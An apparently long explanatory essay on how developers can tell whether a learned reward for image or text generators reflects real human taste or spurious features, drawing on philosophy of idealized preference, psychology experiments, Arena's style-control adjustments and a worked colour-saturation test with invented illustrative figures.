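The word "like" may not mean the same thing in the two premises. In the second, it refers to what some contractors or website visitors chose, often after a few seconds, when asked a particular question. The first is plausible only if "like" means something more settled. If any liking makes a work good for the person who has it, a reader who comes to find a favourite poem shallow has changed without learning anything.

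*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that if disapproving of something made it wrong for you, as a simple moral relativism holds, nobody could be mistaken about morals and reflection would be pointless. Many people would accept the same result for ice cream, but it is harder to accept for novels, because readers sometimes return to a book and decide they misjudged it.

The philosopher David Lewis kept the link between value and liking without making every liking correct. In a paper that first appeared in 1989, Lewis (1999, *Dispositional theories of value*) proposes that a thing of the right kind counts as a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He lists five questions that this definition raises, and each has a counterpart for learned rewards:

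- **What is valuing?** A click on one of two pictures may express delight, mild interest or a wish to finish the task.
- **What kind of thing do we value?** Raters judge whole pictures, but a reward may give credit to a single feature.
- **Which conditions are ideal?** A rater could see a thumbnail for two seconds or live with a print for a year.
- **Who are "we"?** The raters may differ from the people who will use the generator.
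- **Could different things have been values?** If a popular generator changed everyone's taste, its pictures might become good as a result. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

The sceptic's argument works only if the answers to these questions are the same for both premises. Suppose a reading app counts a story as good if subscribers still like it a month later, and the app's contractors preferred the easier of two stories after one reading. Both premises are true in their own sense, but it doesn't follow that the easier story is better for the app.

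Most of the difficulty is in deciding which conditions count as "ideal". For moral rightness, Smith (1989) argued in a companion paper that they are those in which a person deliberates according to valid principles of reason, such as one that makes it desirable to relieve someone's pain. A similar answer for pictures would need principles that connect their features with merit, and if Sibley was right, few such principles exist.

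### Four reasons to discount a preference

Without such principles, a developer can still ask whether there is a good reason to set aside a preference that raters really have. One reason might be that the preference is irrelevant to what they were asked. For example, a rater who marks down a plain face is making a mistake if asked to judge fidelity, but not if asked for a personal preference.

Knowing what raters were asked isn't always enough to tell whether a reward is wrong, though. Someone might use those honest personal preferences to build a leaderboard of how well generators draw. The leaderboard would be wrong even though no rater made a mistake, because it treats what people like as a measure of drawing skill. A reward therefore has to be judged by its purpose, not just by whether raters correctly answered the question they were given.

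A person might also disown a preference on learning its cause. Cutting's students came to like paintings he had shown them for a couple of seconds at a time. A student who learned this might say that the painting still looks good to her, which philosophers would call reflective endorsement of her preference. Another might ask to look again before choosing. None of the accounts of the experiment described earlier reports what students would have said.

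Someone has to find the real cause before such a test is possible. *The limits of introspection* quotes a well-known paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people explain their own responses using ready-made theories about causes rather than by observing their own minds.

Experiments can show what influenced a group's choices, but often not which people were influenced. In the headline experiment described earlier, simple wording raised the share of participants who chose one of the test headlines from 44% to 69%. If simple wording put nobody off, it changed the choice of 25 people in every 100, or about 36% of those who chose a simply worded headline. A researcher who told everyone who chose a simply worded headline that simplicity had decided their choice would be wrong about most of them.

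How the cause is described also matters. A reader may happily admit to liking a poem because it was clear but feel embarrassed to have liked it because it was easy, even though "clear" and "easy" may describe the same quality.

A preference may also fail to last. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while they are living it. By the same reasoning, an owner's feelings about a picture on the bedroom wall count for more than a first impression in the shop. But hardly any liking survives unlimited repetition. Deezer listeners gradually lost interest in new songs after about a dozen encounters, and that doesn't make their early enjoyment an error. How long a preference should last depends on how people will use the work.

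### What would a better-informed rater like?

The remaining reason to discount a preference is that it wouldn't survive wider experience. Peter Railton and Richard Brandt developed the best-known theories of this kind, though they were writing about what is good for a person, not what makes art good. For Railton, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed about themselves and their circumstances, and reasoned without error. Brandt required only available information rather than full information. Applied to poetry, this kind of theory would discount a reader's liking for rhyming AI poems if that liking would disappear once the reader knew what other poems were like.

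David Enoch objected in 2005 that theories basing value on people's desires give no good reason to look beyond what people actually want. Sobel (2009) explains and answers the objection in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch compares looking beyond actual desires to repairing a watch. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and we would have no reason to repair it. Similarly, if liking a picture makes it good, it is unclear why a developer should prefer well-informed liking to any other.

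Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The tester might have them clean their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. These precautions ensure that the person is responding to what each flavour is like, without assuming that one is really the best. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false impression is for the thing as the person imagines it, not for the thing itself. Enoch was not convinced, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

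If Sobel is right, a developer can discount some votes without claiming to know which pictures are good. A rater who liked a thumbnail, for example, hasn't yet responded to the full picture. But his reasoning supports the demand for wide experience less, because someone who reads one poem closely may know what reading it is like without knowing a hundred others. They can't yet know how it will seem on the fifth reading. Sobel's defence therefore gives a clearer reason to ask whether a preference lasts than to ask what a widely read person would prefer.

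Sobel himself had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the idea of full information was unworkable. One of his examples was a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Similarly, a reader who has met a thousand lighthouse keepers in AI stories can't enjoy the next one as a newcomer would. If nobody can know both experiences fully, there may be no single answer to what an informed reader would like. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available, while accepting that they face serious objections.

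### Five features, four tests

The table applies the four tests to five features. In the hypothetical watermark case, raters choose the copy of a photograph with an agency's mark in the corner because the mark makes the picture look professional. An asterisk marks a verdict that still needs direct evidence.

| Feature that raters really like | Does it bear on the question? | Would they stand by it? | Does it last? | Would it survive wider experience? |
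|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Hardly ever | Probably not* | Unknown* | Probably not* |
| Slightly stronger colour | Yes for appeal, no for naturalness | Probably* | Unknown* | Unknown* |
| Easy prose | Yes for clarity, no for originality | Divided* | Unknown* | Perhaps not for some readers* |
| Attractive face | Yes for personal preference, no for fidelity | Unknown* | Unknown* | Unknown* |
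| Familiar style | Yes for personal preference, no for originality | Unknown* | Often rises, then falls* | Unknown* |

Only the verdicts on relevance are firm, because a developer can mostly settle relevance by thinking about the task. The other verdicts depend on how people would respond, which hardly anyone has tested for these features.

There is some indirect evidence about whether people would stand by these preferences if they understood them. People in the chroma experiments rated slightly stronger colour higher for quality but not for naturalness, which suggests that they weren't simply mistaking it for natural colour and might still prefer it if someone explained the preference to them. For easy prose, one trained writer worried that they had judged mainly by readability, but many lay readers named smooth writing as their reason and showed no regret. Experts' dislike of default AI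 prose suggests that some readers lose their taste for it with experience, though people who become experts may have had different tastes from the start.

The tests can also conflict. Someone may enjoy portraits of good-looking sitters for years, yet feel that it is shallow to choose portraits for that reason. The reverse can happen with a good joke, since people may not regret laughing at it but still not want to hear it again.

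A preference for a familiar style is hard to test. To learn whether a viewer raised on sunset postcards would still prefer them after wider experience, we have to show the viewer other kinds of picture. But seeing those pictures repeatedly may itself make the viewer like them more. If the viewer then prefers grey seascapes, better judgement or mere exposure could explain the change.

### The posters students regretted

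Asking people to reflect on their taste can also change it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the others were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and, while nobody was watching, chose one to take home.

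| | Answered unrelated questions | Wrote down reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a Monet or Van Gogh | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction weeks later | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The researchers telephoned the students an average of 25 days after most of the sessions. They asked whether the students still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The satisfaction scores combine these answers, with zero as the overall average.

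According to Wilson and colleagues, the students wrote about features that were easy to put into words, not the features that had made them like a poster. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, though students who hadn't analysed their reasons much preferred the art. Each student's ratings then very closely matched the attitude her reasons implied. A few weeks later, the reasons had probably faded and her usual taste had returned.

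This explanation accounts for only part of the result. If writing reasons reduced satisfaction only by leading students to the wrong poster, those who still chose a painting should have been equally satisfied whether or not they had written reasons. But the ones who had written reasons averaged −0.10 for satisfaction and the others 0.23. That gap is well over half the overall one. Analysing reasons may have reduced satisfaction in some other way, or the students who chose paintings despite their reasons may have differed from the rest. Wilson and colleagues warn that comparisons by type of poster are hard to interpret, because the students chose their own posters and some of the groups were very small.

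An earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam. That could be harmless, since people needn't share experts' taste in jam. The poster experiment is more worrying because it measured the students' own later satisfaction with their choices.

Writing reasons lowered satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses. In that group, students who wrote reasons averaged −0.54 for satisfaction, compared with 0.21 for those who didn't. Among students who had taken more art courses, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. The evidence that the two groups differed is not firm, but the pattern fits the idea that people with more training are better at describing what they respond to.

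The experiment doesn't directly test reflective endorsement, because the students had to come up with their own reasons, some of them probably wrong. A proper test would tell people the actual cause and ask whether they minded. But that question could also draw their attention to whatever is easiest to defend. Wilson and colleagues note that concentrating on a feeling without explaining it doesn't seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way. It may therefore be safer to let raters look again after they learn the cause than to ask them to justify themselves.

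The same problem could affect ratings that developers already collect. ImageReward's annotators described and rated each picture before ranking it. Mannering and colleagues suggested that this may have made them less swayed by attractive faces, but it may also have made them less responsive to qualities they couldn't name. The lay judges who compared human and AI prose had to explain their choices, which may have encouraged them to choose the text whose merits were easier to state.

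Wilson and colleagues accept that examining one's reactions can be useful, because it would be good to weaken some of them, such as racial prejudice, even temporarily. A taste for certain faces in portraits may include prejudice about age or race. A developer could therefore have good reason to discount such a preference, even if the people who hold it are content with it.

### How much of taste can people put into words?

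If people could state everything they value in a work, a better list of reasons would easily fix the poster problem. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such a list would miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including fiction, jokes, news and mathematics. They used choices people had already made, such as votes on stories, prizes for papers and editors' decisions about what to publish, instead of asking raters to compare texts.

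They divided these preferences into three parts by comparing models:

- The verifiable part is what a model can predict from computer programs that check the text, for example by counting or running tests.
- The articulable part is what the model gains when it also receives scores from a language model that applies written criteria, such as whether the rhythm of the prose holds up when someone reads it aloud.
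- The tacit part is what the full model gains by also learning directly from the texts themselves.

They measured each model's accuracy by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit forum, the model with programs and written criteria reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that words and programs could capture was therefore

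(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The remaining 43% is the tacit part. But when the researchers removed the influence of some 70 features they considered spurious, the full model's score fell by about 0.05. By the same calculation, the tacit part would then be a little under a third. Spangher and colleagues give a range of 34% to 43% for this task.

Written criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task. For jokes, written criteria such as misdirection worked surprisingly well, capturing about 85% of the crowd's preference, but programs did badly.

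Written criteria and programs captured everything the full model could predict about which stories editors put on best-of lists, but much less of what it could predict about which stories the public voted for. Across tasks, the tacit part, which the criteria and programs missed, tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with groups sharing unwritten norms.

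To see what the written criteria had missed, two people examined texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing or a twist, and sometimes novelty. Overused idioms were common among the counterexamples. People could recognise these qualities but found it hard to say exactly what produced them. Any written list may therefore miss some of the liking for clear prose and some of the dislike of stale phrases.

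The two kinds of model also gave higher scores to different AI-written stories. The model limited to written criteria scored stories higher for rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Training a language model only on written criteria might weaken these less tangible qualities in its writing. The researchers didn't run that training, though, and no people judged the generated stories.

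The study also covers only text, so the sizes it reports can't be carried over to pictures. Language models proposed or collected the criteria and applied them, and a list written by experienced editors might capture more. The researchers tested many alternative explanations for the gap, but they say they haven't shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. The gap could still include accidental influences on votes that their checks missed. One of those checks was to ask a language model whether a feature was spurious.

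The results are still a reason to be careful with reflective endorsement. A person can't endorse the cause of a preference if nobody can state it, so a rule that accepted only endorsed preferences could exclude a large part of what readers value in fiction. It seems better to count an informed rejection against a preference, but not the lack of a good explanation.

### Spurious for what purpose?

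Since the four tests can disagree, one could call a feature spurious only relative to a stated purpose, population and set of conditions. Spangher and colleagues come close to this when they define a spurious feature as one that predicts people's choices without capturing what the researcher wants to measure. They also note that removing the influence of length or genre changes what the model measures.

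The idea can be made exact. Let r be the number of points a reward adds when only the feature changes. Let v be the change in the work's Bradley–Terry score among the stated people, when they answer the stated question under the stated conditions. The spurious part of the reward is then

r − v

Suppose that making a sitter more attractive adds 0.8 points to a portrait's reward. If the purpose is to please users, and they choose the more attractive version 69% of the time, their preference also corresponds to 0.8 points, so none of the increase is spurious. But if the purpose is to measure fidelity, and people who inspect both versions closely are evenly split on which is more faithful, the whole increase is spurious.

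The causal definition covers features for which v is zero, but this definition also covers features that people do like. In the earlier colour example, raising saturation from 1.2 to 1.8 increases the reward by 1.8 points and lowers people's liking by 1.8 points. The reward is wrong by 3.6 points, even though it was learned from a real preference.

The sceptic can reply that this only moves the choice elsewhere. A developer could choose the people who voted as the population, and keep the question and conditions they voted under. If the reward matches their votes, v then equals r, and no feature they liked can be spurious. A developer who dislikes vivid colour could instead choose a population that prefers muted colour. This resembles Enoch's complaint that philosophers adjust their ideal conditions to get the answers they want.

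The reply is partly right, but many legitimate concepts are relative in this way. A sample of landline owners is biased if a pollster wants to know how the country will vote, but not if the pollster wants to know what landline owners think. Sampling bias still isn't a matter of opinion, because once the pollster has named the population, the bias is a fact that the pollster can get wrong.

Choosing a purpose is also less arbitrary when the reward already has a use. If a company trains an image generator for the public on contractors' votes, it can't escape criticism by saying that it only meant to predict what the contractors would click. The reward should be judged by the preferences of the people who will use the generator, under the conditions in which they will see its pictures. A developer who specifies those people and conditions before looking at the results has much less room to choose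 them to get a favorable verdict.

The four tests help to fill in the definition: what to ask (relevance), what people know when they answer (endorsement), when to ask them (whether the preference lasts), and whom to ask (wider experience). A wall poster and an advertisement can reasonably get different answers, because people will look at the poster for years and the advertisement for a few seconds.

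A developer could use the same reasoning to justify a list of biases to remove from a reward. Attractiveness belongs on the list for a leaderboard of drawing skill. For an app that makes pictures people enjoy, it belongs there only if users would disown their preference for it or if that preference does harm that outweighs their enjoyment. Calling the corrected score the "true" reward without saying whose judgement it represents does not justify either choice.

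The definition therefore leaves developers with a decision about values, but they can make it once for the whole reward instead of separately for every feature they dislike. They can then measure how far each feature's reward departs from the standard they chose. A developer who says only that a reward measures "human preference" hasn't yet made this decision, because the phrase doesn't settle whether the reward should include a taste for attractive faces.

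## How can a developer test whether a rewarded feature is real taste?

Once a developer has decided whom a reward should please and under what conditions, testing a feature means measuring how much the reward changes when only that feature changes, and how much people's choices change with the same edit. The first measurement needs no raters, because software can edit the pictures and the reward can score them. Mannering and colleagues did this with faces, but nobody voted on the edited faces, so the test measured only the rewards. The second needs votes, and the easiest to get are those the developer already has.

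### Adjusting old votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asks why some language models that write long, heavily formatted answers ranked so high on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and describes an adjustment called style control. The ordinary ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has one strength, β. Style control adds a term for style:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

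Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then normalises the result to get z. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates all the strengths and style weights together.

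Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type each had a weight of 0.031 or less. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation beats an equally strong rival about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which means that much of the apparent preference for lists came from their association with length. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

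The same method could handle the earlier example of the strong generator with a vivid style. That generator wins 70% of its contests with the weak one whichever picture is more vivid, so the fit would correctly give colour no weight. This works only because each generator makes some vivid and some muted pictures. If each had a single style, the developer couldn't use the votes to separate the effect of colour from that of skill.

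Style control fails as a correction for taste when people really like the style. Suppose two generators draw equally well, but one uses slightly stronger colour and wins 55% of votes because of it. Style control assigns that advantage to γ and gives both generators the same strength. This is right for a leaderboard of drawing skill, but correcting a reward this way would remove something people wanted, along with any shortcut.

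For questions of taste, γ is therefore more useful than the adjusted ranking, because it estimates how much voters like the feature. The estimate is rough because, as LMSYS points out, a model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better, and γ for length would then include some of the voters' preference for quality.

Arena later extended the adjustment to emoji and tone, and expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the ranking. Voters chose very positive answers over neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of that preference may come from better answers, but a user who enjoys a cheerful reply has no reason to want all of the preference removed. Voters also chose very negative answers over neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. A single correction for tone would be wrong for those requests.

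According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped adjusting its search ranking for style in August 2025 and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects in search. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some votes for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the earlier replies in a conversation. Correcting for position can't remove any real taste, but correcting for organisation might, since people may like a conversation to continue in the same voice.

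### Changing the feature on purpose

An experiment avoids most of these doubts. In the simplest version, a developer shows people two copies of a picture that differ only in the feature, in random left-right order, and asks which they like better. Both copies come from the same generator and prompt, so neither can confound the result. But the edit may have side effects, such as a change of mood, and the result applies only to the size of change tested. The test may also exaggerate how much people care about the feature, because it is the only thing they can choose by. To check this, the developer can have a separate group of raters compare each copy with the same unrelated picture, then see how often each copy wins.

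Testing several strengths of the feature takes a few times as many votes as testing one, but it shows where the preference peaks. This keeps the developer from assuming that people who like a little more colour want much more. It doesn't show whether the preference depends on the question voters are asked.

To test how the question affects raters' choices, the developer can randomly assign half of them to choose the picture they like better and half to choose the sharper one. If raters tend to pick the more strongly coloured picture as sharper when the edit hasn't changed any detail, a halo effect is likely. This comparison needs many people, because distinguishing 55% in one group from 50% in the other takes about 1,560 independent choices per group by the usual statistical standards.

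A developer can test whether a preference is widely shared by recruiting a different population and showing both groups the same pairs of responses. If their choices differ, the preference is stronger in one group, but neither group is necessarily wrong. Comparing votes from two websites is a poor substitute. For example, the French site compar:IA had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data were in French, as Termignon and colleagues report. Its votes might differ from Arena's because French speakers have different tastes, but also because of the language or the prompts, nearly a third of which concern science, technology or education. The site also requires no account, so researchers know little about who voted.

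Asking the same people again after a week helps to separate stable tastes from guesses. To find out whether people tire of a feature, a developer needs to expose them to it for longer. The developer could give people a picture as their phone background, randomly assigning each person the natural or the vivid copy, and offer a swap after two weeks. Both groups will know their own copy equally well, so familiarity should favour neither copy much. If 30% of people with the vivid copy swap it, but only 20% of those with the natural copy do, people are less satisfied with the vivid one after living with it. Detecting that difference takes about 290 people in each group. Two weeks may still be too short for a picture that people will keep for years.

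The last test tells raters that the pictures differ only in colour, then lets them look again and revise their choice. A second group should look again without this information, because a second look alone can change people's minds. The developer shouldn't ask for written reasons, because writing them made students in the poster experiment less satisfied with their choices. If votes for the vivid copy fall only in the informed group, some people probably don't stand by their preference, but others may be switching to the answer that sounds more sophisticated. This test needs two large groups and two rounds of votes, so it makes sense only for a preference that has passed the tests that take less work.

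### A saturation test from start to finish

Suppose the company behind a picture app suspects that its reward overrates colour. It first writes down its standard: which of two full-size pictures the app's users would rather keep, when they view them on their phones. It also decides that a preference weaker than 55% is too small to matter. The number of choices it needs is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

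Here p is the true share of people who prefer the edited copy. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. If p is 0.55, n is about 780 choices. It falls to about 190 if p is 0.60 and rises to about 4,900 if p is 0.52.

These choices must be independent. If 39 people make 20 choices each, the 780 choices are not independent, because someone who likes strong colour will tend to choose it repeatedly. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, each choice provides about a third as much information as an independent one.

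The company then follows these steps:

1. Take 780 recent prompts that don't mention colour, and make one picture for each.
2. Multiply each picture's chroma by 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Check that the software hasn't changed the hue or lightness, or flattened detail where colours reach the limit of the screen.
3. Score every copy with the reward. The average change from the original at each level is r. If the reward uses a different scale, first rescale it so that a one-point gap between ordinary pictures predicts 73% of votes for the better one.
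4. Ask 780 users to make five choices each, one at each level, always between an edited copy and its original. Each choice should use a different prompt, and each pair should go to only one user.
5. At each level, convert the share p who chose the edited copy into Bradley–Terry points with v = ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtract v from r.

At ten seconds a choice, the 3,900 choices take about 11 hours of people's time in total. The results in the table are invented. They follow the earlier colour example, in which liking peaks at 1.2 and the reward rises by three points per unit of saturation, and they assume that the app's generator starts at 1.0:

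| Chroma multiplier | Chose the edited copy | Change in liking, v | Change in reward, r | Spurious part, r − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 35% | −0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 | 17% | −1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The margin of error for each share is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the 55% at 1.2 is distinguishable from an even split. The reward correctly scores that copy higher, but by three times as many points as the votes justify. If the company had tested only 1.4, it would have found an even split, because 1.0 and 1.4 are equally far from the peak, and might have wrongly concluded that people don't care about colour.

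Testing five levels gives five chances of a false positive, so the company should choose its main comparison, such as 1.2 against the original, before it collects any votes. It should also sort the prompts by mood in advance. In the earlier example of carnivals and funerals, about 50 choices for each kind of prompt would probably reveal the opposite preferences that the average hides. The company can then run the slower tests on the 1.2 copy alone.

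Different patterns of results lead to different verdicts:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every share, with its margin of error, lies between 45% and 55%, but the reward changes | The reward has probably learned an accident of the data |
| The share rises above 50% and then falls | People like the feature up to a peak |
| Stronger colour wins for some kinds of prompt and loses for others | The taste depends on the request |
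| Stronger colour also wins when people judge sharpness | There is probably a halo effect, so these votes are a poor measure of sharpness |
| The app's users like it, but another group doesn't | It is a real taste for this app, but not for a product aimed at the other group |
| The preference fades with time | It counts for pictures people see once, but not for pictures they keep |
| Informed raters drop the preference, and the comparison group keeps it | There is a case for discounting it |
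| The preference passes every test, and r is close to v | The reward reflects a real taste |

A share of 53% would be inconclusive, because its margin of error spans about 49.5% to 56.5%. The company would need more votes to tell whether voters had a preference or were indifferent.

### Can simulated raters replace people?

A language model could make 3,900 choices much faster than people can, and some survey companies already offer panels of simulated respondents. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well these simulated respondents reproduce people's taste in music. They used a 2012 survey in which 9,249 Americans had said whether they liked each of 17 genres. They gave three language models each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and type of neighbourhood, and asked the models to answer as that person. Repeating this 60 times for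 each person produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

The models overstated liking for most genres: GPT-4.1 for 10 of the 17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 13 and DeepSeek R1 for 14. The largest error was about 64 percentage points, for folk music:

| Share who like the genre | Real people | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 76% | 89% |
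| Pop | 37% | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 11% | 14% |

The models exaggerated liking for some things more than others, so comparing two things doesn't remove the error. Real people liked pop about twice as often as folk, but GPT-4.1's simulated people liked folk much more often than pop. Collecting more answers from the models, even half a million, only makes the wrong figure more precise.

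The simulated respondents also combined tastes in the wrong ways. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre went with liking another, for all 136 pairs of genres. The simulated links had a correlation of only 0.06 with the real ones. For example, blues and classic rock had a fairly strong link among real people (0.40) but almost none among simulated ones (0.04). So the simulated respondents would be a poor guide to which users share a taste, as well as to the average.

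All three models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. They also judged genre names without hearing any music, so the study doesn't directly measure how well a model that can see pictures would judge colour. But a developer would need real votes to find out.

AI judges of pictures have problems too, because they can disagree with each other. Ban and colleagues trained one generator separately on the Arena reward and on PickScore, then had two AI judges compare each version with the original. With one judge, the Arena version beat the original 50.7% of the time and the PickScore version 46.1%. With the other, the PickScore version did better, at 51.7% to the Arena version's 41.7%. Without people's votes, a developer couldn't tell which judge was right.

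According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has ranked models since July 2026 using both its users' votes and rewards trained on those votes. Such a reward may predict what those users would choose, but it can't reveal a shortcut in their votes because it learned from them. Using AI judges to prepare a test is safer. They can, for example, find edits that accidentally changed a face, but people should still make the choices.

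### What to do after each verdict

If colour has no effect on people's choices, the developer should repair the data. One way is to add training pairs that show the same picture at different saturations, labelled as ties. Another is to change colours at random during training by much more than the 5% that Ban and colleagues used. Both methods would also remove a real taste for colour, so the developer should use them only after finding that colour has no effect. After retraining, the developer should score edited copies again and include edits to contrast and brightness, because the reward may now rely on those instead.

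If liking peaks at some level of colour, the reward should stop rising there. The company can add its 3,900 new votes to the training data, since they cover levels of colour that the original raters may never have seen. It would be quicker to subtract the measured r − v from each picture's score. The straight-line correction that Mannering and colleagues used for attractiveness wouldn't work here, because it can't turn a score that rises steadily into one with a peak.

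To apply such a correction, the company needs to know how saturated a new picture is compared with the generator's ordinary output. Ban and colleagues solved a similar problem with pictures that drifted towards photographic realism by comparing each picture with one that the original generator had made from the same prompt.

They also found a way to stop a generator from exploiting a reward. When a detector found a known fault, they cancelled any positive preference reward for that picture but left negative rewards unchanged. Avoiding the fault earned no bonus, so the generator couldn't raise its score just by satisfying the detector. In comparisons made by an AI judge, the generator trained this way with the Arena reward beat the original 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% when avoiding faults earned a bonus. For colour, this method would remove the incentive to go past the peak without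 pushing pictures towards grey, but an oversaturated picture would also lose its reward for good drawing.

If the taste depends on the request, the reward should too. Ban and colleagues had a language model label how literally the user wanted each prompt followed, and penalised unrequested additions only when the prompt was strict. With the Arena reward, this raised the win rate against the original generator from 60.5% to 64.2%, according to an AI judge. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and the model's labels for strictness matched theirs 89.5% of the time. A similar label for mood could let a reward favour strong colour for a carnival but not for a funeral, though it would miss prompts that only hint at a mood.

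If people keep their preference in every test and the reward matches it, the developer should leave the feature alone. Correcting it would make the pictures worse by the standard the developer chose. But this result applies only to the generator tested. If the next generator already makes pictures with 1.2 times the old chroma, multiplying by 1.2 again would bring them to 1.44 times, well past the peak.
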